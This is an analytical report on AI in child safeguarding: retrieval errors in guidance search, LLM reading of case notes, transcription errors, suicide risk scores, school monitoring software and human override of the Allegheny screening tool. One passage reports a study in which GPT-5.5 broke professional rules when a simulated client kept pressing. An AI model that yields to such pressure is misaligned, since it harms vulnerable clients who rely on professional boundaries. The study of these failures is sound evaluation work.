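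### Real documents, wrong answers

Early chatbots invented court cases. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that systems with retrieval more often cite real documents that are out of date or separated from the conditions that govern them. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements, but its explanation fits safeguarding guidance well. Whether a rule applies depends on who issued it, for whom and when, and the passage that best matches a question may contain none of those facts.

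The counsellor's question, "Must I tell the parents?", doesn't mention a country, for example. It closely matches the American code's expectation that counsellors inform parents of a serious and foreseeable risk, but poorly matches the English instruction to speak to the designated safeguarding lead (DSL), which is about a colleague. An English counsellor who followed the closer match would skip the DSL and go straight to the family.

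Similarity search does not easily filter out superseded guidance because successive editions of a document tend to repeat most of their wording. In 2026 the Department for Education expanded its guidance on whether to inform parents, so a 2025 copy left in a shared folder could supply an answer that looks official but lacks the new text. The newest edition can also be the wrong one to use, because a government can publish a rule months before it applies.

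A condition can be lost when software splits or shortens a document. Under the English guidance, the designated safeguarding lead considers informing the parents if this does not place the child at additional risk. If an excerpt ends before that condition, or a summary omits it, the remaining text reads as unconditional advice to inform the parents. De Martim gives the example of an item in Brazil's constitution that names religious bodies and temples but does not contain the rule about them. That rule is in the article's opening clause, which a search may not return.

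The fourth failure is treating an empty search of a pupil's file as evidence that there are no concerns. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives a business example in which a system was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018 and answered that it had raised nothing, although the documents did not cover the matter. A system that made the same mistake with a pupil's file would report "there are no concerns about violence at home" when it had only found no entry about violence. The search might miss an entry because the note is in a restricted child protection file that the tool cannot open, or because a colleague filed it under a sibling's name.

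Explicit rules can prevent some of these errors. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on about 73,000 Chinese official documents. One was Google's Gemini File Search, which answers questions about documents that customers upload. The other, DeepKnown, labels each document with its dates, region and intended subjects, and excludes documents that do not apply before ranking the rest. DeepKnown fully answered 189 of 200 questions, and Google's service 166. Of the 15 answers from Google's service that scored zero, six were blank, two had no citation and seven were wrong despite having citations.

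Those seven wrong answers cited an average of 13 documents each, so a long list of sources does not show that an answer is accurate. When asked about an allowance for graduates with doctorates in one district of Shenzhen, the service gave the amount as 80,000 yuan, but the source document set it at 200,000.

The company that sells DeepKnown ran this test, and the two products use different language models and indexes, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Labelling also adds a risk, because a mislabelled document can be excluded before the search begins. A school has far fewer documents and could get much of the benefit by removing old editions and foreign codes from the folder its tool searches.

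### The same case with the note and without it

Two versions of the 14-year-old's case involve the same tool and the same question. In both, the tool shows the current English rule, including its condition about additional risk, and makes no recommendation.

The first time, it also shows the two-year-old note as the colleague wrote it, with a name, a date and the words "unconfirmed concern about violence at home". The counsellor connects the note with the condition in the rule and asks the child, in private, what home is like now. The DSL finds out from the note's author what happened next, and consults children's social care before anyone contacts the parents.

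The second time, the colleague had written the note in shorthand as "poss. DV, rang MASH, NFA", meaning possible domestic violence, a call to the local multi-agency safeguarding hub, and no further action. The search does not match this to a question about parents, so the tool reports "No concerns about home recorded". The condition about additional risk is still on the screen, but nothing on file seems to meet it. With repeated self-harm and no visible reason to wait, the DSL rings the mother before the end of the school day.

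Staff made all the decisions both times, and each was reasonable given what they could see, but one missing line changed who heard first. The right to override the software would not have helped the second DSL, who had no recommendation to reject. A question that staff ask whatever the file contains might have helped. Following NICE's advice to ask early and in private about violence at home would have given the child a chance to supply what the search missed, though a frightened child may still not answer.

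A retrieved note can also mislead. If the tool summarises an "unconfirmed concern" as a "history of domestic violence", the DSL may refer the family to social care because of an unconfirmed suspicion. Staff need to see the original entry, its date and its author.

### A test on real case notes

The closest evidence on how often software misses what matters in a child's file comes from a large Canadian child welfare agency, which worried that some families stayed under its supervision for too long. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) obtained 52,748 case notes on 720 families. They used Llama 3.1, a small language model that runs on a local computer, so the notes did not have to be sent to a company's servers.

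Each family's plan set out activities, such as learning to control anger. For 100 families, the model summarised each note and then judged, yes or no, whether the summary indicated work on a given activity. The first author read all 6,031 notes by hand for comparison and took unclear ones to two colleagues at the agency. In the table, kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

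| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes wrongly flagged | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

The model was worse on longer cases, where a worker would most want help with the reading. Many misses involved abbreviations. One note recorded that a hospital, named only by its initials, had put a client on a "Form 1", and the model did not connect this with an activity about mental health treatment. False alarms often came from vague goals. When a family's goal was to strengthen its "support system", the model flagged almost any mention of support. The researchers had also replaced people's names with a general label to protect privacy, so the model could not tell which parent had done what, though the human reader could often work it out from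 pronouns and context.

A larger model would probably recognise more of the abbreviations, and much stronger models existed by the time the study appeared. But a larger model could not settle what counts as relevant, because the professionals themselves were unsure. In one case, the plan called for a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between the parents. Moon and colleagues had to discuss whether the notes about this counted as progress, and found that managers and frontline staff could reasonably disagree.

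The model was more useful for tracing themes. The researchers gave it a list of subjects, including custody, health and conflict, and asked which ones each note mentioned. Plotted over time, the results showed the longest cases drifting from their plans as new troubles arose, such as a parent's drug use or arrest. A supervisor could use such a chart to see that a plan was out of date. There is less evidence that the theme labels are accurate, though, because two of the researchers only spot-checked them and the study reports no error rate.

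A theme chart can also be useful with a few wrong labels, whereas a single error can make a search for one old note fail. The miss rate of 13% to 15% comes from a different task and does not apply to a school's file. Still, a tool that missed relevant entries at a similar rate would be a poor basis for saying that nothing is on record.

### What a model produces without the right document

When a search finds nothing useful, or staff use a chatbot without a search, the answer comes from what the model learned in training. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested this knowledge against 392 principles from Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists. It put 1,377 multiple-choice and 2,612 open questions to 14 models, all fairly small. Another language model checked the open answers for breaches such as making false claims, disclosing confidential information and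 inventing credentials.

Every open question came with an instruction to answer in the context of Australia, but nearly all the models referred to American institutions or services in some answers. One answer gave the number of an American suicide prevention line. A counsellor who names the country in the question therefore reduces the risk of a foreign answer but does not remove it.

Specialised products were no safer. The general model Qwen2.5-14B answered 85% of the open questions acceptably and without an ethical breach, compared with 65% for Crispers-14B, a version trained further for mental health work. Medical models mostly did better than mental health ones. A school should not take a label such as "trained for counselling" as evidence that a product follows a profession's rules.

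These were small models, some of them already old. *When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including the much stronger GPT-5.5, on 1,058 Chinese-language scenarios. GPT-5.5 broke a professional rule in 7% of its first replies. When a simulated client kept pressing for up to 15 replies, it did so at some point in 31% of the conversations. The simulation searched for pressure that would work, so ordinary use should produce fewer breaches. Even so, if a professional rephrases a question until the answer is convenient, that answer is less reliable than the first one.

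### When software writes the record

Transcription tools record a conversation and turn it into a case note. Social workers have adopted them quickly, and 85 British local authorities were using one product in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the effects of AI on society. The article describes the institute's study of the same name, which covered 17 local authorities. The study's 39 interviews were mostly with social workers who used the tools, but also included managers and outside experts, according to Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, who spoke in the webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

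Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some spent half as long on writing, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. They could look at the person in front of them instead of a laptop, and several had stopped working in the evenings. At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said a pilot there had saved staff up to nine hours a week on average. The figure is the council's own, and the team had many vacancies.

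The errors could be serious. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one tool recorded suicidal thoughts when the client had not talked about suicide. The social worker caught the error and told the researchers that it might have had consequences later if it had reached the file unchecked. In the 14-year-old's case, the same error would turn the child's denial of any plan to die into a record of one. A DSL who was waiting until morning because of that denial would then have reason to act at once, and might ring a violent home because of something the child never said.

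Other mistakes did reach official files. One interviewee had seen a child's record with the wrong names in it, and another with a passage about somebody's cat. Irrelevant detail can bury the important part of a conversation. Bruff described a document that dwelt on such detail when the social worker needed it to record the parents' intense arguments and the child's distress about them. A reader could easily miss the problem with such a note because nothing in it is false.

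Nobody knows how common these errors are. The interviewees were confident they caught the errors in their own records but worried about those they saw in their colleagues' work, which suggests some of the confidence was misplaced. Local authorities have mostly evaluated how much time the tools save. Parker also points out that the fair comparison is with an overstretched social worker's notes, which may be no better, but the study did not make that comparison.

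The child's consent is another difficulty. Some children dislike having a recording device in the room because it reminds them of police interviews. A 14-year-old who has just asked for secrecy might say much less once the counsellor switches one on, which would make even an accurate record less useful.

### How much a human check reassures people

The usual answer to these errors is to have a social worker review every note and take full responsibility for it. People who use care services seem to value that review. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?*, recruited 1,127 carers in England for an online experiment and analysed 1,102 responses. Each carer read about Alex, an adult with mobility problems whose needs a social worker was assessing. The social worker either typed notes by hand, used an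 AI summary after checking and correcting it, or used an AI summary unchecked. The scores below are the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process… | Notes by hand | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| respected privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
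| gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Checked AI notes did about as well as handwritten ones on fair information, with no statistically significant difference. However, review did not restore trust in privacy, and privacy matters most to a child who has asked for secrecy. The carers were judging an adult's assessment and were not a representative sample, so the figures are weak evidence of how children would react.

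The experiment also described the check as thorough. In practice, a family cannot see how carefully anyone has read the note, and Bruff found that social workers did not agree on what the check should involve. Some skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it into the file. Others went through it line by line and saved no time, and Parker reports that some spent hours checking.

### What a check involves, and when it cancels the saving

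To check a rule, the counsellor opens the cited document, confirms who issued it and for which country and setting, makes sure the edition is in force, and reads the surrounding paragraphs for conditions. Checking two or three citations takes a few minutes, which is usually still quicker than searching from scratch. Checking a file entry takes less time if the tool links to the original.

An AI-written note is harder to check, because its source is the conversation. Only someone who was there can compare the draft with their memory, preferably the same day. Where the two differ, they can go back to the recording if the service has kept it. The draft saves the time it would have taken to write the note by hand, minus the time spent checking and correcting. If a note on a 40-minute conversation takes 30 minutes to write by hand, a counsellor who spends ten minutes carefully reading and correcting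 the draft saves 20 minutes, but playing back the whole recording would take ten minutes longer than writing the note.

A sensible compromise is to check closely every statement that someone might act on, especially about suicide, violence, who said what and what the child denied, and to read the rest once. This would catch invented suicidal ideation. It is less likely to catch a slight but persistent bias in how the software describes girls and boys, which Parker expects to be harder to spot than a plain error. Managers may also want the checking time for other work. One hoped that the tools would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If the extra visit uses up the time saved, social workers are likely to skim the statements they should be checking closely.

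Omissions take the longest to check. Confirming that a note exists takes one click, but confirming that it doesn't means reading the whole file, which is the work the software was supposed to save. The Canadian families had 73 notes each on average, or roughly 18,000 words, which takes well over an hour to read. That is too long for a routine query, but it may be worth it before a phone call that nobody can undo. In a school, it is often quicker to ask the DSL, who may remember the family and know about a note that the search missed.

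## Can a risk score settle whether to break confidence?

A professional can check a retrieved rule against its source, but a risk score is harder to check because it reduces a file, a set of messages or both to one number. Suppose the school's software gives the 14-year-old a score of 0.15, meaning a 15% chance of acute risk. That score is not enough to decide whether to ring the mother, because scores for suicide and self-harm are often wrong, and even a correct one leaves out much of what the decision depends on.

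### Why accurate software can produce mostly false alarms

*Sensitivity* is the share of people at risk whom the software flags. *Specificity* is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value*, the figure a counsellor needs when an alert arrives, is the share of flagged people who are at risk.

Take an invented school of 1,000 pupils, 20 of them at acute risk, and software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

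| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At acute risk | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not at acute risk | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 95% of the pupils correctly, but only 18 of its 67 alerts (27%) are right. Pupils who are not at risk are so numerous that a 5% error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are pupils at risk. An alert is still informative, since it raises the chance that a pupil is at acute risk from 2% to 27%. But the software misses two pupils who are at acute risk.

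The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of pupils who are at risk. If the same 20 pupils were in a district of 10,000, the same software would flag 18 of them and 499 others, and only 3.5% of its alerts would be right. A single accuracy figure in a brochure is therefore of little use. For example, a newsletter article from the National Board for Certified Counselors, NBCC (2025), repeats a claim that AI tools are 72% to 93% effective at identifying suicide risk. A school cannot work out from this how many of its alerts would be false, because it would also need the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate.

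### Why an accurate probability does not decide

Now suppose the score is exactly right: of every 100 children who score 0.15, 15 are at acute risk. Let B be the benefit of breaking confidence when it is needed, and C the harm of breaking it when it is not, both compared with keeping the confidence. If p is the probability that it is needed, breaking confidence is worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C).

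The right-hand side is the threshold, p*. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so C can be set at 1. One of the two DSLs who disagreed about phoning the mother might judge that a needed call does nine times as much good as a needless call does harm. That DSL's threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 0.10. The other, more worried about the call, might put B at 3, which gives a threshold of 0.25. At a score of 0.15, the first would phone and the second would not. They agree about the probability but disagree about values, and better software would not resolve that disagreement.

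Whoever sets the level at which software sends an alert makes the same kind of judgement. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, a study of a prediction model used in health care, notes that the choice depends on how much missed cases matter compared with false alarms. A school that accepts a vendor's default setting lets someone else make that judgement.

Professional codes also set thresholds for breaking confidence, though not in numbers. Once a student poses a serious and foreseeable risk, ASCA expects counsellors to notify parents even if the danger seems relatively remote. If "remote" meant one chance in a hundred, calling would be justified only if a needed call did at least 99 times as much good as a needless one did harm. That ratio may be reasonable for a child with supportive parents, but it is much less so for one who is afraid to go home.

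### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares only two choices, but the DSL has others. Asking children's social care for advice, for example, might bring a smaller benefit than ringing the mother but do far less harm if the worry is unfounded. Suppose the cautious DSL gives it a benefit of 2 and a harm of 0.2. At a probability of 0.15, ringing the mother has an expected value of −0.40, so a DSL who considered only whether to ring would do nothing, even though asking for advice has an expected value of +0.13.

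A DSL could also delay the decision to learn more. If a private conversation with the child lowered the estimate from 0.15 to 0.05, neither DSL would ring, and if it raised the estimate to 0.40, both would. Waiting an hour could therefore end the disagreement, but it would leave the child exposed for that hour if the danger is immediate.

The 14-year-old can also change the calculation by agreeing to tell one parent with the counsellor in the room, since nobody would then be breaking confidence. A needless call can harm other pupils too, because they may hear about it and keep quiet, leaving both the software and the staff with less information.

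The most serious omission concerns B, because the score estimates the danger the child is in, but the formula also assumes that telling the parent reduces it. If the parent is the violent adult in the old note, telling them could make things worse, even if the child is at acute risk. B would then be negative, and no probability would justify the call. The child would still need urgent help, but from somebody else.

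### How well models predict suicide and self-harm

Real models do worse than the software in the invented school. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with a total of 35 million records. The table gives its results for cohort studies, which follow a whole group of people and record what happens to them.

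| Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | 46% | 95% | 17% |

More than half of the people who later died or needed hospital treatment had been classed as low risk. At a sensitivity of 45%, the software in the invented school would find 9 of the 20 pupils at risk, miss 11 and raise the same 49 false alarms. Case-control studies, which compare selected patients with selected controls, reported a sensitivity of 82% for self-harm, but that design tends to overstate accuracy. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the older questionnaires and not accurate enough for screening or deciding who gets treatment.

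A high-risk rating is more often right when the outcome is common. Spittal and colleagues calculate that, for a model near the top of the accuracy range they found, such a rating would be right 0.1% of the time for suicide in the general population over a year, and 66% of the time for further self-harm among people discharged from hospital after self-harm. The counsellor would still learn little from a forecast of further self-harm, because the 14-year-old has already described harming themselves repeatedly. Self-harm is also far more common than suicide. Mizrahi, in *Self-harm and Suicide Risk in Young People*, cites a pooled estimate that 17% of 12- to 18-year-olds have self-harmed at some time. A school therefore needs to know which outcome a "risk score" refers to, and over what period.

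Most of these studies drew on adults or patients of all ages, but results for young people are similar. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, a separate meta-analysis, reports a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 96% for self-injury without suicidal intent.

The older questionnaires show that a tool can miss few deaths and still be useless. Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, applied four scales to 4,000 hospital visits for self-harm in England. Of the visits they could follow up, 18 were followed by suicide within six months. One scale had rated 12 of those 18 as low risk, and another had rated 15 as low risk. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule rated only two as low risk, but it did so by placing 89% of all visits in its higher category. About 0.5% of the visits in that category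 were followed by suicide, the same as in the whole group, so a higher rating did not indicate a higher risk of suicide. These results rest on only 18 deaths, and people aged 18 or under made only 14% of the visits. Steeg and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which scales predicted repeat self-harm less well than the clinician's or patient's own rating of the risk.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, guidance for mental health practitioners, reports that staff had rated 80% of patients who died by suicide as low or no risk at their last contact. A low rating is therefore poor grounds for reassurance, though the ratings may still carry some information. If staff rated 95% of all patients as low or no risk, for example, the remaining 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, four times their share. Better data may not help much because, according to NHS England, suicidal impulses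 can change within minutes, and many people who act on them had no plan shortly before. The 14-year-old's denial could be honest and still be out of date within hours.

### Should guidelines rule the scores out?

NICE tells professionals not to use risk tools, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home from hospital. It wants the assessment to focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. A teacher can do this without a score, by finding out how serious the injury is, how distressed the child is, whether there is immediate concern for the child's safety, and whether there is a safeguarding problem, a care plan or a need for specialist referral.

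Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that this advice is firmer than its evidence supports. NICE's review included just two studies, and both compared ratings by different kinds of clinician rather than testing whether using a tool changes patient outcomes. The committee relied mainly on its own experience, including for its concern that services would use low scores to refuse care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept this concern but point out that clinicians without a tool may also refuse care wrongly, and that nobody has shown whether this happens more often with a tool or without one. Fazel helped to develop some of the tools in question.

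They are right about the gap, and trials are the way to fill it. But they do not want services to adopt tools before such trials either, so the dispute does not justify a school using a score to decide whether to break confidence. The dispute is mainly about whether guidelines should rule out tools that may yet prove useful.

ASCA's code allows American counsellors to use risk assessments where their district requires them, but treats them as a way to gather information and only one part of the process. A score can add to a counsellor's concern, but a low score never justifies dropping it. A counsellor who reports the result to parents should not play down the danger because the score was low, since the report is meant to get the parents to act, not to give them a final judgment of the risk.

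### Language models that read messages

Language models are better at recognising a crisis in what somebody has just written than at forecasting one months ahead, which is harder. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that the company Sword Health built for mental health chatbots. Psychologists posed as patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled each of 1,134 messages as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk to others. They labelled 3.7% as a risk of either kind. When set to catch 90% of those, the best classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe messages. One general-purpose model, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, wrongly flagged 82%.

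At that setting, a little over half of the best classifier's alerts would be right. When Spittal and colleagues pooled the forecasts, they found that 6% were right for suicide and 17% for self-harm. However, the classifier's test included only about 42 risky messages, and the messages were written by psychologists, not teenagers. Risky messages would also make up a much smaller share of the total in a school that scans everything pupils type. If one message in 10,000 signalled a crisis, the same classifier would raise about 340 false alarms for each true one.

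Farinhas and colleagues warn that needless escalation can damage rapport and make people less willing to disclose. They recommend treating an alert on a single message as one input to a continuing assessment. Their classifiers analyze one conversation at a time, so they could miss a child whose messages grow more worrying over several weeks.

### What school monitoring software finds

Many American schools already scan pupils' writing in this way. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to schools. Twelve monitor pupils around the clock, ten use AI to flag activity, and six have people review what the software flags. Two offer a crisis response by their own staff, who may decide to call the police.

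One of the best-known companies is Gaggle, whose software covers about six million pupils. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how the software scans what pupils search for or write on school devices and accounts, and sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to Gaggle's reviewers. If the reviewers think it may be serious, they alert the school, by telephone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the child.

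Companies do not publish their false-alarm rates, so the figures come from districts. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle sent the schools of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nothing of concern, and over 200 came from homework. The remaining third or so deserved attention, which is close to the 27% in the invented school, although Gaggle's reviewers had presumably already removed the most obvious mistakes. In Vancouver, Washington, the software flagged about 10% of all pupils in a year, and about a quarter of the pupils at one arts school. A girl there ended up in the principal's office because her short story had a mildly violent scene.

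No district can count the pupils in danger whom the software missed, because nobody knows about most of them. A serious disclosure can also reach staff with the wrong label. Alongside's software, for example, marked suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

### What a false alarm costs

The harm an alert causes depends on who responds to it. In Tennessee, Gaggle's monitoring software flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke about killing people, which she had made in a chat with friends. Police arrested her that morning. Her mother told Lurye that the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. The software was only part of the cause, because state law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive also said the school had not used the product as intended. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary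 psychiatric hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved a child's life, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

In a survey for *Hidden Harms* (2022), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, 44% of teachers said they knew of monitoring leading to police contact with pupils. This figure does not measure the share of alerts that led to such contact. Two years later, CDT (2024) found that fewer teachers and pupils reported incidents going to the police, but discomfort with monitoring had grown.

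An alert can also break a confidence that has nothing to do with danger. Bryan and Lurye found at least six Vancouver pupils whose writing about their sexuality or gender may have reached school officials through alerts. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff had found it helpful.

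Monitoring may discourage the searches and conversations it is meant to catch. In CDT's 2022 survey, about half of pupils said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew they were being monitored. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Oklahoma, told reporters she had stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. A Vancouver counsellor who values the alerts said pupils find a way round the software once they know it flags them. The pupils who most want secrecy have the strongest reason to write somewhere else, though none of this evidence measures how many pupils go without help because of monitoring.

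### The case for alerts

The same Vancouver counsellor said Gaggle was good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, and that families often had no idea until the school called. A pupil near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, typed messages knowing that a staff member would read them. The district's former superintendent took this as a request for help. In Lawrence, school officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026) describes the evening alert that prompted the Florida counsellor Brittani Phillips to make a phone call. The alert reached an adult when no one at school was watching.

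Speed is the clearest advantage, because no counsellor could read so many messages so quickly. In IndyStar's *Schools can monitor students to the keystroke. Is it worth it?*, Gaggle's founder says that the company typically calls the school about seven minutes after a pupil types a suicide note, and that adults have found children in the middle of an attempt.

No one knows how many lives monitoring saves. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Gaggle has claimed to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, using measures it designed itself. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring lowers suicide rates. Individual rescues can still be real, but they would be hard to prove even if they were common, because a rescue leaves no death to count.

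The best experimental support for alerts comes from medicine. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 561 patients. When a model predicted a high risk, clinicians saw either a pop-up that interrupted their work or a notice that did not. The pop-up led to significantly more face-to-face assessments. The trial did not establish whether these assessments prevented any suicidal behaviour, but prompting a conversation is a sensible use of an imperfect model.

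This use is easier to defend under the threshold formula. A friendly private talk does little harm to a pupil who turns out to be fine, so C is small and a low probability is enough to justify the talk. One Vancouver counsellor welcomed false alarms as a chance to meet pupils she did not know. An alert that is right 27% of the time is a good reason to talk to a child the same day, but a poor reason to send the police or ring a home that may be violent.

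Conversations take staff time, however. At half an hour each, conversations about the 67 alerts in the invented school would fill most of a working week, and 49 of them would be with pupils who were not at acute risk. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* summarises a report's argument that identifying pupils at risk at best achieves nothing if there is no support to offer them. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, roughly the cost of employing one more counsellor.

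## Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Searches miss entries and risk scores are often wrong, so a human in the loop protects a child only if that person notices the mistake. Evidence on whether people do is mixed. In one American county, child protection staff often investigated families whose risk scores were too low because of a software fault. In several experiments, doctors abandoned correct answers after reading bad advice from software. Much of the difference seems to depend on what people know beyond what the software shows them.

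### Three kinds of mistake

An error of *commission* means following bad advice. For example, the software recommends informing the 14-year-old's mother today, and the counsellor rings her even though the child went quiet when the conversation turned to home. An error of *omission* means missing something because the software did not flag it. A summary leaves out the note from two years ago, and the counsellor never asks about violence. A *wrongful override* means rejecting good advice. The software shows the note and suggests asking about home first, but the DSL decides the note is too old to matter and rings the mother.

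Automation bias takes two forms, commission and omission. Wrongful overrides often come from the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. A warning that makes staff more suspicious of software may therefore reduce errors of commission but increase wrongful overrides. A study that plants only bad advice cannot show whether people have become better at judging advice or just trust all of it less.

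### The Allegheny score and the people who read it

The best-known test outside a laboratory happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to investigate, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

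*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the score worked. Developers trained two statistical models on the county's records from April 2010 to July 2014. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and the other the chance of a further call about the child. Both used the family's past contact with child welfare, public benefits, the courts and behavioural health services. The software ranked each estimate from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest number that any child in the family received from either model. A score of 20 placed a case in roughly the top twentieth, but did not mean that danger was nearly certain. The models predicted what agencies and callers would do, which is not a direct measure of abuse.

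Besides the score, workers had the caller's account and the county's administrative records, which contained hundreds of items about the people involved. They could open these records themselves instead of relying on the score.

A removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label. The worker could still screen out the call, but only with a supervisor's approval, so disagreeing with the software took more effort than agreeing with it.

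### What workers did with the wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the models' inputs, so some workers had seen miscalculated scores. Most of these scores were close to the correct number, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. They left out calls with no score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals between January 2015 and December 2017, from both before and after the launch.

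Workers clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but they chose different calls. Among families whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers sometimes overrode the software, however. They investigated 66% of the families labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those who should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Workers were about equally likely to investigate families who belonged in the mandatory group whatever score was displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

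Later decisions partly supported these choices. Of the families investigators visited in the 11 to 15 band, they accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Scores that were too high caused more trouble. In every band except the highest, workers investigated overestimated families at least as often as correctly scored ones. They also visited 57% of mislabelled families, compared with 45% of families overall. What the caller said may have justified some of these visits, but the label probably led to some needless ones.

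De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers departed from wrong scores. They had heard the call. They could see a family's real history in the records even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw information. The tool didn't explain its scores. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have assumed the list was complete and not opened the records.

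### What the Allegheny study cannot show

The study measured agreement with the recalculated score, which can be wrong about a child. That score may also have used information that wasn't available during the call, because details such as who the alleged perpetrator was could change afterward.

A more basic problem is that workers could have departed from a wrong score without noticing that it was wrong. The fault could turn a family's history into zeros, but a long history of serious reports would have worried a worker who never looked at the score. The result shows that wrong scores did not stop many workers from acting, but it doesn't show that they recognised an error. They seem to have compensated family by family without realising that the software had a fault.

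Researchers would have to show wrong scores at random to separate the two explanations, which De-Arteaga and colleagues consider unethical when real children are involved. The team also could not vary the workers' training, their access to records or the supervisor's role, so its reasons for the good results are informed guesses. The figures on services cover only families whom somebody visited, so nobody knows how many of the others needed help.

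### Race, the critics and the tool's present standing

After the tool launched, the share of Black children investigated fell slightly and the share of white children rose slightly. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that the workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's would have been alone. The main findings held when the researchers repeated the analysis with corrected data the county sent them in April 2022.

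Both supporters of human discretion and critics of the tool can cite this result. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out that the county introduced the software partly to correct call workers' biases, but the workers ended up correcting biases in the software. On this view, the tool made their job more complicated, and a family's protection from the software's bias depended on which worker took the call.

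The criticism is fair, but it does not show that Black families would have fared better without the tool. Two before-and-after studies, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince in 2019 and by Rittenhouse and colleagues in 2024, found smaller racial disparities once workers had this kind of tool, though the effects on children's welfare were less clear. These results are compatible with Stapleton's, because software can be more biased than the staff and still help them make fairer decisions if they use it as one piece of information among several.

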